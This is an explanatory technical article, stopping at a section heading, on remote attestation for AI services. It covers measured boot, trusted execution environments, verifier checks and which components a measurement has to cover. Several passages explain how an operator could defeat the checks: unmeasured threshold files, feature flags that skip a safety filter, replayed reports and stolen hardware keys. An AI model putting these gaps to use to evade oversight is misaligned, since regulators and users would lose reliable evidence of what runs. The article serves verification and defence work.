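# Attesting AI deployments: what the measurement covers and who controls the hardware keys

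## How a machine reports what software it is running

In remote attestation, a machine uses a signed report to prove to a distant party what software it loaded. This serves people and organizations that depend on a computer run by someone else (the operator), such as a hospital that sends records to another firm's system, a bank that exchanges transactions with one, or the users of an AI service. Without attestation, they have only the operator's word for what software the machine loaded.

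A regulator might allow a company to sell access to only one version of a language model, audited by an outside laboratory, and only with a safety filter that screens each request. If the company declares that it complies, the regulator still needs proof. An inspector who visits the data centre learns only what ran that day. Logs cover a longer period, but the software under suspicion writes them. Sokolov (2026) works through almost exactly this case in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. An operator can swap the model or disable the filter and still provide complete, correctly signed records, because a valid signature shows only that the software held the signing key. Conclusive evidence has to originate below that software, in hardware that the operator cannot rewrite.

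### Who takes part

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for such arrangements. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334. The document defines roles, five of which matter here, without prescribing a message format or type of processor.

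| Role | What it does | Who fills it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The server that runs the model |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | Software that the regulator runs or trusts |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The regulator, or a user about to send a prompt |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester's hardware measures and signs correctly | The manufacturer of the chip |
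| Reference-value provider | Supplies the measurement that approved software should produce | The laboratory that audited the software |

One party can fill several roles. A phone app that checks a server's report and then sends the user's prompt is both verifier and relying party. Other combinations defeat the purpose of attestation. If the operator supplies the reference value and nobody else has examined the software behind it, a matching report shows only that the operator is running the software it chose. If the operator also runs the verifier, the regulator has to trust the operator's word that the report matches.

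Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish two routes for the evidence. In the "passport" arrangement, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result, and can show that result to any number of relying parties. In the "background-check" arrangement, the relying party receives the evidence itself and forwards it to a verifier it chooses. Passports save work for a service with millions of users, but all the users have to trust the same verifier.

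### Hashes and the chained register

The evidence relies on cryptographic hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a digest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies the commonly used functions in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015). NIST calls them secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given digest, or two different files with the same digest. A 48-byte digest can therefore stand in for a file of many gigabytes, since files with matching digests can be treated as identical.

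A server loads many pieces of software in turn as it starts, and the order matters as well as the contents. A program that runs before the security controls start, for instance, escapes them. Machines with measured boot therefore keep a register in protected hardware. Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. It can only extend it:

r ← H(r ∥ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ∥ means "joined end to end". The register starts from a fixed value, say zero, when the machine restarts. Suppose that the machine loads three components: firmware F, an operating-system kernel K, and a serving program S that contains the model's safety filter. The register takes these values:

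- r₁ = H(0 ∥ H(F))
- r₂ = H(r₁ ∥ H(K))
- r₃ = H(r₂ ∥ H(S))

If the operator replaces K with an altered kernel K′, H(K′) differs from H(K), so the second step hashes a different input and yields r₂′ instead of r₂. The third step then hashes r₂′ ∥ H(S), and the final value differs from r₃ even though S is unchanged. The two final values could match only if two different inputs somewhere in the chain had the same digest, and the hash function makes such a collision infeasible to find. Reordering changes the final value for the same reason. If the machine loads F, then S, then K, the last step hashes an input that ends in H(K) instead of H(S).

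The operator also cannot restore the register to the approved value r₃ afterwards. That would require a value x for which H(r₂′ ∥ x) equals r₃, which means finding an input that hashes to a digest fixed in advance.

An altered component could falsify its own measurement, so each component measures the next one before handing over control. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device whose read-only memory measures the bootloader (the program that finds and starts the kernel), after which the bootloader measures the kernel. A malicious kernel can falsify any measurements it makes later, but the bootloader has already recorded the kernel's own digest. No earlier component measures the read-only memory, so the verifier relies on the endorser for this bottom layer, called the "root of trust".

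Real boot sequences are longer than three components. *PCR Boot Events*, published by the strongSwan networking software project, lists 136 events from one Ubuntu machine's log, each of which extended a register. A verifier can repeat the hashing from such a log and compare the result with the signed register values. The log needs no protection of its own, because an edited log produces a different result.

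The same construction appears when a cloud server starts a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares the physical one with others. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe AMD's version. A security processor on the chip goes through the virtual machine's initial memory page by page, hashing together the digest so far, the hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. Changing one byte, or placing the same code at a different address, gives a different result. The final digest is the launch measurement, which stays fixed while the virtual machine runs. In a typical launch it covers the firmware, the kernel, a small initial file system, the kernel's command line and the processor's starting state. It does not cover software loaded later from a disk or over the network. Measured code can hash that software as it loads it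 and add the hashes to a protected register, which gives a runtime measurement.

### Trusted execution environments

A correct measurement is of little use if the operator can change the software afterward. On an ordinary cloud server the operator can do this through the hypervisor, the program that divides the machine among its virtual machines, because it can read and write all of their memory. The company in the example could start the audited software, collect an accurate report, and then remove the filter from the running program.

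A trusted execution environment (TEE) closes this route. In *SoK*, Schneider, Masti and colleagues (2022) surveyed commercial and academic designs and found no single accepted definition, but the designs share four aims: a launch that outsiders can verify, isolation while the software runs, safe access to devices, and protected storage. The first two matter most for attestation. TEE here means a part of a processor's operation that is isolated from the machine's operator and can produce an attestation.

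Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single application. They offered little memory and required developers to write software specially for them (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). AI services mostly use a later form, the confidential virtual machine, which places a whole virtual machine with its own operating system inside the TEE. Existing software runs in it with few changes. AMD's version is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), and Intel's is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions).

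In SEV-SNP, for example, the chip's security processor generates a separate encryption key for each virtual machine, and the hypervisor never holds it. The memory controller encrypts the virtual machine's private data as it leaves the processor, so the hypervisor can read only ciphertext in those pages. Encryption alone would not stop the operator from swapping encrypted pages or restoring old copies, so the hardware also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of physical memory and the address where it belongs. It raises a fault when an access does not match the table. The operator can still deny the virtual machine resources or shut it down. The design also assumes that whoever houses the computer will not physically attack the running chip, an assumption that is harder to rely on when the operator under suspicion owns the building.

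Large models do most of their computing on graphics processors (GPUs), which are outside the CPU's encrypted memory. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential computing mode to protect this computing. Each GPU has its own identity and produces its own attestation, and the CPU and GPU can encrypt the traffic between them. A verifier of an AI deployment therefore has to judge at least two pieces of hardware evidence, which the confidential virtual machine usually bundles together. RFC 9334 calls such an arrangement a "composite device", whose trustworthiness depends on all its parts.

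### One exchange, step by step

Somebody has to calculate the reference value before any exchange. For SEV-SNP, a published tool computes the expected launch measurement from the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system, the command line and the number of virtual processors. An auditor who wants to tie that value to source code needs a build that produces the same files byte for byte, since even a timestamp that the compiler embeds can prevent a match.

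The exchange then runs as follows. The details are those that Asad and colleagues give for AMD's hardware.

1. The verifier draws a random number, the nonce, and sends it to the confidential virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine creates a fresh key pair for an encrypted connection. It hashes the public key together with the nonce, and passes the hash to the security processor with a request for a report.
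3. The security processor assembles the attestation report, which is about a kilobyte long. The report holds the launch measurement, the chip's firmware versions, the settings under which the virtual machine started, and a 64-byte field containing the hash from step 2. The processor signs all of this with a key that derives from secrets AMD fused into that one chip.
4. The verifier obtains a certificate for the chip's key and follows the chain of certificates up to AMD's root key. It should already hold its own copy of the root, since an attacker on the network could substitute a false one. It also consults AMD's list of revoked certificates.
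5. The verifier checks the signature on the report. A valid signature indicates genuine AMD hardware. It shows nothing yet about whether the software is the right software.
6. The verifier compares the measurement with the reference value. It also confirms that the 64-byte field matches the nonce and the connection key, that debugging is off, and that the firmware is no older than the oldest version it accepts.
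7. If every check passes, the relying party releases whatever it was holding back. A user's app sends the prompt over the encrypted connection. A model developer's key server sends the key that decrypts the model's weights.

The nonce in step 1 prevents replay. Without it, an operator could save one valid report, replace the software, and keep presenting the saved report. The connection key in step 2 prevents the operator from passing off a genuine report from an honest server while the user's traffic goes to a different one.

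A nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier chose that number, but it doesn't show when the measurement took place. A report signed just now may contain a launch measurement taken months earlier. Timestamps could in principle date each measurement, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock, because the only clock is outside the protected environment.

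Sokolov tested the core of the exchange on one workstation, using a software emulation of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that keeps measurement registers. One register held a stand-in value for the model. The report passed with an unaltered boot and a fresh nonce. With a different model value in the register, the signature was still valid, but the register no longer matched its reference value. An old report presented against a new nonce failed the freshness check. A forged model output also failed, because the signed data included a hash of the original output. The checks worked as intended in these cases, but the test used no physical security chip or real model. It therefore could not show how well any hardware protects its key, or whether the measurement of a real model would cover everything that matters.

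Attestation has its effect at step 7, though people who design such systems tend to focus on steps 3 to 6. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body behind the TPM, states that a verifier does nothing for security if it only files its results where nobody reads them. Gloria Z argues that a deployment must not load weights or accept user data until the relevant parties have accepted its report. Otherwise, sensitive data sits for a time in an environment that no outsider has checked. Withholding the decryption key enforces this order, since an unapproved deployment has only encrypted weights and cannot run the model.

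### Which AI services use it

Gloria Z lists services already in production from Apple, WhatsApp (Private Processing), Google and Tinfoil. All of them use attestation to support a promise that the company running the model cannot see what its users send. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, adds Microsoft's Azure Confidential AI Inferencing. Its published policy specifies which versions of the model, runtime and system prompt are approved. Anthropic has also published a technical approach to confidential inference.

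Attestation for regulators or auditors is still mostly a proposal. Bicakci designs a system for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. An appeals body could confirm which model and scoring rubric were used on a given application, while both stay hidden from applicants, who might otherwise tailor their writing to them. Gloria Z argues more generally that oversight could build on the commercial products, because an auditor checks a report in nearly the same way as a user's app does. The steps are indeed similar, but the auditor wants to establish a different claim, and a report that supports a promise of privacy may not support that claim.

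### From a verified report to a true claim

The report contains a measurement m, and the operator claims a property P, here "the audited model answers every request, and the safety filter screens it". A successful exchange establishes that a valid signature covers m and that m equals the reference value m*. The relying party needs two more premises to conclude P.

- **The measurement fixes the property.** Every deployment with the measurement m* has the property P, whatever the operator does to the parts that the measurement leaves out.
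- **Only genuine hardware can sign.** A valid signature over m exists only if a genuine chip recorded m for software in a real TEE.

Given that only genuine hardware can sign, the valid signature shows that some real TEE loaded software with measurement m. Since m equals m*, and the measurement determines whether the software has property P, the deployment has P. The logic is sound, so anyone who disputes an attestation must dispute one of the premises.

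Suppose the safety filter reads its blocking threshold from a file that the measurement doesn't cover, and the operator edits that file so that the filter blocks nothing. The software's measurement is still m*, the chip signs an accurate report, and every check passes, but the claim is false. Gloria Z considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, since they let an operator evade it without breaking any cryptography. The premise also depends on somebody having examined the approved software, because a measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether its filter works.

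The premise about hardware fails if someone obtains a chip's key, or persuades the manufacturer's certificate system to vouch for a key of their own. They can then sign a report containing m* without a TEE or the approved software. The manufacturer could also do this. More thorough measurement does not prevent it, because the forger can simply copy the approved value. Protecting the key does not fix an incomplete measurement either, since the signature on it will still be valid.

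How much the measurement has to cover depends on P. For a promise of privacy, it must cover every piece of code that could send a user's words out of the TEE, but which model writes the answer matters little. The regulator in the example needs proof only of the model's identity and its filter's settings. If the weights and filter settings are loaded from a disk after launch, a launch measurement of firmware, kernel and serving program could satisfy the users while giving the regulator no proof of either.

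## Listing what the measurement has to cover

A language-model service might promise that its operator cannot read users' prompts, that a specific model answers, or that every request passes through a specific filter. Whoever builds or judges an attestation has to settle the wording of the promise first, then list what could make it false.

### Three claims and what each depends on

For the privacy promise, the list must include settings as well as code, because one setting can make approved code store a prompt or send it elsewhere. *Trust & Threat Model*, from NVIDIA's guidance on confidential AI services, warns that confidential computing does not stop an application from logging its users' messages. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a set of design principles from Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, adds two risks. The TEE might run in debug mode, which lets the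 operator watch the program, or it might be allowed to contact too many outside services.

Gloria Z gives an example in which nothing malfunctions. A user runs an AI assistant in a TEE on a rented server and confirms from the attestation that the server loaded the right software. But the assistant gets its answers from a model that another company hosts, so that company receives every prompt.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program in the TEE be a generic loader, which can fetch and run whatever model its owner supplies. Users then have only one program to examine. But two services with different models can produce the same measurement, so the measurement is no evidence of which model is answering.

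To support the promise that this exact model answers, the measurement has to cover much more than the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) develops cryptographic proofs that a stated model produced an answer. It calls hashes of the weights and their scaling factors "necessary and not sufficient", because the model's configuration, the preprocessing of its input and the method of choosing its output also have to be authenticated.

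How much of this counts as part of "this exact model" depends on the claim. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that hashes the weights once at startup, together with an adapter (a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model). It then ties each output to that hash and to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's text. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signing the responses of hosted models, has a much narrower aim and explicitly does not prove which exact weights were used or that there were no hidden prompts. Both schemes use the word "attestation", but only the first would expose an operator who had quietly added an instruction to the system prompt.

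For the filter promise, the list has to include the filter, its settings, and every path by which a request could reach the model without passing through the filter. It doesn't matter which model answers. Jin, Duan and colleagues built such a system for AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026). A measured wrapper contains the filter and handles everything that goes into or out of the agent. The developer's agent, which stays secret, loads afterward and is not measured.

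When the researchers changed a line of the filter's code, the measurement did not match in any of the 10 trials. Verification also detected an altered response in all 100 trials. Both sets of trials changed only things that the measurement or the signature covered. The agent is the weaker point because it might bypass the filter if it can run commands inside the TEE. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only prompt files that cannot execute.

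Jin and colleagues' content filter also relied on Llama Guard 3, a classifier that ran on an outside service. The measured code determines which service receives the text, but not what software that service runs. They leave the verifier to decide whether to trust the service.

### A definition of completeness

Gloria Z describes measurement completeness as the launch measurement covering every component that influences inference (running the model). This doesn't fit a privacy claim. It includes the weights, which usually don't need to be measured for privacy, and leaves out a background program that copies prompts to a log, which must be measured even though it doesn't influence any answer. She also writes that flags and arguments must be measured when they affect "the important inference properties", which makes the requirement depend on what the measurement is for.

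A definition can make that tie explicit. The following one is a new formulation, taken neither from her post nor from a standard. Let m be what the hardware and the measured code have measured, u everything that the operator can still choose without changing m, and x the user's request. Then:

**m is complete for a property P if P holds for every x and every u that the measured code accepts.**

Accepting an input means running with it instead of stopping. The choices in u include files, environment variables, replies from other machines, and the order and timing in which these arrive. The definition covers every x because a request can carry its own settings and the operator can pose as a user.

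A single bad u is enough to show that a measurement is incomplete. For example, suppose the filter with an unmeasured threshold file gives each request a score s(x) between 0 and 1, and blocks it if the score is at least the threshold t. The operator claims that the filter blocks every request scoring 0.8 or higher, but the code accepts any number for t. If the operator sets t to 0.95, a request that scores 0.9 gets through, and the claim is false.

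There are two remedies:

- **Measure u.** Measured code hashes the threshold file into a protected register before the filter reads it. A file with t = 0.95 then produces a different register value, and the verifier rejects the report.
- **Restrict u.** The measured code refuses to run unless t ≤ 0.8. The operator can still make the filter stricter without a new reference value. The claim holds for every threshold that the code accepts, because if s(x) ≥ 0.8 and t ≤ 0.8, then s(x) ≥ t and the filter blocks the request.

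If neither is practical, the operator has to make a weaker claim. An operator who cannot fix the threshold could still promise that the filter scores every request.

The definition doesn't identify which inputs belong to u, and no tool can be relied on to find them all. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft led by the US research organization MITRE, requires checks on "all" software in the TEE, meaning everything that the operator and the platform vendor have declared in a baseline, plus a check that no undeclared executable has loaded. An undeclared threshold file could pass unnoticed because it isn't an executable. Somebody therefore has to list the inputs, and if the operator writes the list alone, the relying party again has to take the operator's word.

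### The components of one service

The table lists sixteen components of a service that runs a language model in a confidential virtual machine, with a GPU, a separate filter, and tools such as web search. "Yes" means the operator could make the claim false by changing that component alone. "With tools" means this is possible if the model can use tools that reach outside the TEE. "This exact model" means the audited weights, run with the settings the auditor tested. The "Filters" row covers the filter's own model and settings. The last column gives common practice, though services differ. In that column, "Fixed at launch" includes the whole boot sequence up to the kernel, whether or not the launch measurement covers it.

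| Component | Operator cannot read prompts | This exact model answers | Every request passes this filter | When it is normally set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fixed at launch |
| Kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fixed at launch |
| Boot arguments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fixed at launch |
| Drivers, including the GPU's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loaded later |
| Inference engine (runs the model) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loaded later |
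| Weights | With tools | Yes | No | Loaded later |
| Adapters | With tools | Yes | No | Loaded later |
| Tokenizer (splits text into units for the model) | No | Yes | No | Loaded later |
| Numerical precision (bits per number) | No | Yes | No | Loaded later |
| System prompt | With tools | Yes | No | Changed daily |
| Sampling settings (how randomly the model picks words) | No | Yes | No | Changed daily |
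| Filters | Yes | If they rewrite answers | Yes | Changed daily |
| Feature flags (switches in installed software) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Changed daily |
| Tools | Yes | If a tool calls another model | If a tool can run commands in the TEE | Loaded later |
| Retrieval data (documents added to the prompt) | With tools | If the audit fixed the documents | No | Changed daily |
| Routing (which machine or model gets a request) | If it handles decrypted text | Yes | Yes | Changed daily |

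The firmware and kernel can defeat every claim because they control all the software above them. A compromised kernel, for example, can replace a program after it has been measured. The location of the firmware and kernel hashes depends on the platform. On AMD's hardware, the launch measurement covers the virtual machine's initial memory. That memory includes the firmware, but it includes the kernel or its hash only if the launch setup puts it there. An ordinary cloud virtual machine may start with only the firmware and load its kernel from disk afterward. On Intel's TDX, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, the launch measurement covers only the firmware, and the rest of the boot sequence is measured into runtime registers. In both of these cases, a verifier who compares only the launch measurement has not checked the kernel.

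The measurement has to cover settings as well as code. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists registers for the boot order and for whether Secure Boot, which blocks unsigned boot software, is on. A single boot argument can turn off a protection in a kernel whose hash is correct. Higher in the software stack, feature flags can similarly turn on a log, select a different model or skip the filter. As Gloria Z points out, the presence of a program does not guarantee that it runs, so the filter's hash may still appear in the measurement when the filter is skipped.

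If the model can use tools, the privacy list has to include several more components. An altered system prompt could make the model include the user's message in every web search, and the approved search tool would then send it out. Different weights or a planted document could have the same effect. Without tools, these components can still change what the user reads, but they have no obvious way to carry the user's message out of the TEE.

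Routing can defeat a privacy claim before the prompt reaches the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one arrangement in which the service provider decrypts the prompt and forwards it to the TEE, and another in which only the TEE can decrypt it. In the first, the provider has the decrypted prompt before it reaches the TEE, so measuring the TEE more thoroughly would not keep the prompt private from the provider.

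A report on the model one server runs also doesn't show that this server produced a given answer. The IETF draft *AIR v1* (2026) proposes a signed receipt for each request. The receipt ties the model's identity and hashes of the input and output to the platform's attestation. A verifier still has to check that attestation separately.

The "Inference engine" row is harder to measure than it looks because much AI software is written in Python, which can fetch or generate more code as it runs. Spina and colleagues warn that a system that hashes files may never record this code. They recommend also monitoring the running programs for unexpected behavior, but concede that a careful attacker can stay within the expected pattern.

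Commercial services concentrate on the upper rows. Cohere, which sells a confidential model service, lists measurements of the firmware, kernel, inference workload and container policy, and of the GPU's firmware and driver. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for evidence on the CPU, GPU, guest image (the virtual machine's software), launch configuration and firmware before a key server releases the model's key. This focus suits a service whose main promise is confidentiality, but a regulator who wants to know which system prompt was in use would need to check where such a list covers it.

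The list can also run longer than sixteen rows. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* records whether the virtual machine allows remote login or a root shell, a command line with full control of the system. Either could let an administrator change almost any other component after it has been measured.

### Measuring exact contents or measuring a rule

To measure a file's exact contents, the measured code hashes the file and the verifier accepts only one value. This gives the strongest evidence, but every edit needs a review and a new reference value. That is manageable for a kernel that changes every few months, but filter rules that change daily would need a daily audit, or else everyone would update the reference value without examining the change.

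The alternative is to measure a rule and the code that enforces it, and let the contents vary within the rule. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential version at Microsoft's Azure cloud for containers, which are packages that hold an application and the files it needs. Cloud providers often start a standard virtual machine first and add the customer's containers afterward. The launch measurement covers the virtual machine's operating system and the guest agent, the program inside that starts containers. It doesn't cover the containers, because the operator's software outside the TEE decides which ones to send, with which commands and in what order. Without a measured rule, the operator could present a valid report, obtain the customer's data and then load a different container.

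Parma closes this gap with an execution policy, which works as follows:

1. The customer writes a list of everything that the guest agent may do.
2. The operator's software hashes the policy and puts the hash in the host-data field of the attestation report, which cannot change after launch.
3. The guest agent receives the policy, hashes it again and checks that the two hashes match.
4. Before each action, the agent checks whether the policy allows it.

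The policy governs 17 kinds of action. For example, before the agent mounts part of a container's file system, it checks that a hash of that part's entire contents matches one in the policy. Before it starts the container, it also checks the command, environment variables, working directory and attached storage. Johnson and colleagues measured less than 1% overhead from these checks, beyond the overhead of running in the TEE. Microsoft used the design for its Confidential Containers service.

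The checks allow one report from launch to support a claim about everything that happens afterward. Johnson and colleagues argue by induction. Let s₀ be the state at launch, and P(s) mean that the property holds in state s:

- P(s₀) holds.
- If P(s) holds and the policy allows action a in state s, then P still holds after a.

P therefore holds after any number of allowed actions. In terms of completeness, u is now a whole sequence of actions, and the agent accepts a sequence only if the policy allows every step.

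The hardware does not check the second premise. A policy that allows any command would receive an equally valid attestation, so somebody has to read the policy and judge it. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the same mechanism in the Confidential Containers software, where the verifier has to check that the launch measurement matches the approved virtual machine, that the hash in the report matches the expected policy, and that the container hash inside the policy matches the approved container. A verifier who checks only the launch measurement knows that a genuine agent is enforcing some policy, but not which one.

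Parma's policy still names exact hashes for the containers. A looser rule would be "accept any file signed by X". X could then issue an update without changing the measurement, so verifiers would need no new reference value. But under the definition of completeness, P would have to hold for every file X has signed or will sign, so the claim would also depend on X's staff, signing key and review process. If X is the operator, the rule protects the relying party from outsiders but not from the operator, but it may be quite reasonable when X is the auditing laboratory. Even then, it should set a minimum version, because an old file with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

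Some rules don't need a signer. For example, a filter could accept a new list of banned topics only if it contains the whole audited list, so the operator could add entries but never remove them. Like the cap on the threshold, this rule allows only changes that preserve the claim. It works where changes in one direction are plainly safe, which is true of a blocking list but hardly true of a system prompt or a new set of weights.

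The verifier can also apply the rule. Imamura describes how Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture records the path and hash of each file its settings cover, and extends a protected register with each entry. The verifier can accept any hash on a list of approved versions and reject versions with known flaws. It sees exactly which version loaded and can withdraw approval without waiting for new software from the operator, but it has to keep its list current.

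Spina and colleagues combine these approaches. They hash the files that hold system prompts and filter rules, and recommend keeping these files separate from the application's code so that changes to them can be distinguished from changes to the code. For retrieval data, they use a signed list of permitted sources, which can contain hashes that fix the contents of document collections, or addresses of databases. Whoever runs a database listed by address can change its documents every day without changing the measurement, so the measurement doesn't establish what the model reads from it.

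### Whether coverage gaps are the likeliest failure

In a June 2026 post for the Technical Governance Fellowship of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Gloria Z judged that coverage gaps are perhaps the most likely failure, partly because they can occur in many places.

The table supports her point about the number of places. Only three of the sixteen components are normally fixed at launch. Seven load later and six may change daily, so even a launch measurement that includes the kernel and its arguments leaves thirteen for another mechanism to cover. Six components can defeat all three claims unconditionally, and one of these, feature flags, changes often. A gap can also arise without bad intent, because an engineer who adds a flag to fix an urgent fault may not think of the measurement.

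But the thirteen chances of failure are not independent. In a Tinfoil design that Gloria Z describes, the launch measurement covers the hash of a configuration file and a small boot program that enforces that file. The boot program also collects the GPU's attestation. A mechanism like this can cover many rows at once, provided the configuration file mentions them. The risk also varies with the claim. Each of the sixteen components can defeat the claim about the model under some condition, while thirteen can defeat the privacy claim and nine can defeat the claim about the filter.

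The table also counts opportunities, which don't show how often operators miss one. Gloria Z relies mainly on an outside audit of WhatsApp's AI service for that, and the audit emphasized omissions from the measurement. One audit is weak evidence for a ranking, and a review of a service's design is more likely to find a missing setting than a stolen hardware key.

She separates how likely a failure is from how hard it is to prevent. She considers omissions hard but solvable by known methods, and calls the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem. An operator can fix an omission with a new software release, but that would not help against a stolen chip key. Her argument about likelihood is most convincing for a commercial operator whose engineers forget things or cut corners. It is weaker for a government that secretly breaks a treaty in its own data centers, because she considers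 extracting keys from the chips comparatively easy there, so the government might not need to look for an omission.

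## Measuring model weights, configuration and GPUs

A launch measurement usually leaves out the model's weights, partly because of their size. A model with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 GB. To include it in an AMD launch measurement, the chip's security processor would have to hash about 34 million extra memory pages before the virtual machine could start. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar limit on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's cloud TEE. These enclaves have no disk, and running one can take several times as much memory as the image it starts from, so the researchers sent the weights in after launch.

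Secrecy is another reason, because the operator's software supplies the virtual machine's initial memory and the operator could read any weights placed there. A developer who wants to keep the weights secret encrypts them and holds back the key. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the key server releases the key only after checking the attestation report. The virtual machine cannot decrypt the weights until that report has passed, so if the report contains a hash of the unencrypted weights, somebody must have computed it in advance.

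A service can also leave the model outside the TEE. Jin and colleagues left out both the agent's model and the filter's classifier, so their attestation gave no evidence of which weights either used. Even without the weights inside, the TEE added 25% to 38% to response and filtering times. The server also cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a typical small one, mainly because everything the enclave runs has to fit in memory.

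### Hashing the whole file

The simplest way to measure weights inside the TEE is for measured code to read them into protected memory, hash them, and extend a runtime register with the digest before the model answers any requests. The verifier then compares the register with a reference value from the auditor. Intel's TDX provides registers for this. AMD's SEV-SNP report has none, so the measured code needs a software TPM inside the TEE, or it can hash the digest into the report's 64-byte field together with the nonce and the connection key. The field gives weaker evidence because it holds whatever the software supplies for that one report, while a register's value depends on everything added since launch. With the field, the verifier relies on the measured code to supply the right digest each time.

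The emulated TPM in Sokolov's experiment exposed a substituted model value, but that value did not come from a real model file. His verifier was also a minimal stand-in that did not check a manufacturer's certificates. He says the next step is to use a real security chip, a full verifier and a model that is actually measured. He also notes that not all deployments measure their models today.

If the code hashes the file on disk and then reads the file again to load the model, the operator, who controls the disk, could supply different bytes the second time. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by replacing the Python command that opens files. The replacement copies the file into protected memory and hashes it in the same pass, and the model then loads from the copy.

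In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) measured how much time hashing and attestation add when language models run on an Intel TDX virtual machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. They timed each model with and without these steps, first for a single prompt and then for a session of 50 prompts.

| Model | Size | Time to hash | One prompt: without / with | 50 prompts: without / with |
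|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 GB | 27 s | 14.5 s / 43.3 s | 227 s / 256 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 GB | 16 s | 22.1 s / 40.6 s | 471 s / 490 s |
| Phi-4-Mini | 7.15 GB | 15 s | 13.4 s / 29.9 s | 233 s / 249 s |

The paper reports the overhead for Llama as a share of total time, which was 66% for one prompt and 11.4% for the session. Measurement therefore made one prompt take about three times as long and the session about 13% longer. Nearly all the extra time went on hashing the weights, which a server does once when it loads them. At Llama's rate of 0.55 GB per second, hashing a 140 GB model would take a little over four minutes. That delay hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it matters more for a service that starts extra copies of a model when demand rises.

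Signing a report for every answer can also slow a model down considerably if its answers are quick. Duddu and colleagues tested models of up to 59 MB in Intel's SGX, without a GPU. Measurement and attestation added at most 0.35% to the time needed to train a model or test its accuracy, but between 40% and 3,955% to the time for a single answer. The highest figure comes from a tiny model that answered in 0.75 milliseconds, while the hardware needed 29 milliseconds to produce the attestation. They reduced this delay by creating a signing key at startup, attesting it once, and using it to sign the answers. This cut the added time for the tiny model from 29.7 to 0.88 milliseconds. The paper's table lists the result as 1.17%, but 0.88 milliseconds on top of 0.75 is 117%. For a language model that takes seconds to answer, either method would add little.

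### Putting a hash tree in the launch measurement

A hash tree allows the launch measurement to cover the weights before they load. Linux has a feature called dm-verity that does this for disks. Someone preparing the model divides the file into blocks of 4,096 bytes and computes a 32-byte hash of each one. These hashes fill further blocks, 128 to a block. Hashing those blocks gives a smaller set of hashes, and the process repeats until everything fits in one block. The hash of that block is the root. For the 140 GB model, the numbers are:

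| Level | Contents | Blocks of 4,096 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The weights | 34,179,688 |
| 1 | Hashes of the data blocks | 267,029 |
| 2 | Hashes of the level 1 blocks | 2,087 |
| 3 | Hashes of the level 2 blocks | 17 |
| 4 | Hashes of the level 3 blocks | 1 |

The four levels of hashes take up about 1.1 GB, less than 1% of the model's size. The root is 32 bytes, so it fits in the kernel's boot arguments. If the launch measurement covers those arguments, changing any byte of the model changes the root and therefore the launch measurement.

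The weights and the tree can both stay on the operator's disk, because the kernel checks what it reads. To use one block of weights, it does the following:

1. It hashes the block and compares the result with the block's entry in level 1.
2. It hashes that level 1 block and compares the result with the entry in level 2.
3. It hashes that level 2 block and compares the result with the entry in level 3.
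4. It hashes that level 3 block and compares the result with the entry in level 4.
5. It hashes the level 4 block and compares the result with the root in the boot arguments.

If any comparison fails, the kernel does not supply the data. An operator who alters a block of weights would also have to alter its hash in level 1, which changes the hash of that level 1 block, and so on up to the root. The five steps hash 20,480 bytes, which takes about 37 microseconds at 0.55 GB per second. The kernel keeps tree blocks it has already checked, so the next block of weights usually needs only one new hash.

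Loading a whole model this way takes no less computation, because a language model normally needs all its weights in memory and the kernel ends up hashing all 140 GB as well as the tree. But the verifier can tell from the launch measurement which weights the machine is able to load, and the kernel checks the same bytes that it passes on. Several processor cores can also check different blocks at once, whereas an ordinary hash of one file has to go through it in order.

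The protection works only if a measured startup program turns on dm-verity and loads the model only through it. One dm-verity setting logs a mismatch but supplies the data anyway, so the measurement has to cover the settings as well as the root hash. Every new model needs new boot arguments, and therefore a new reference value for the launch measurement.

### Logging each file

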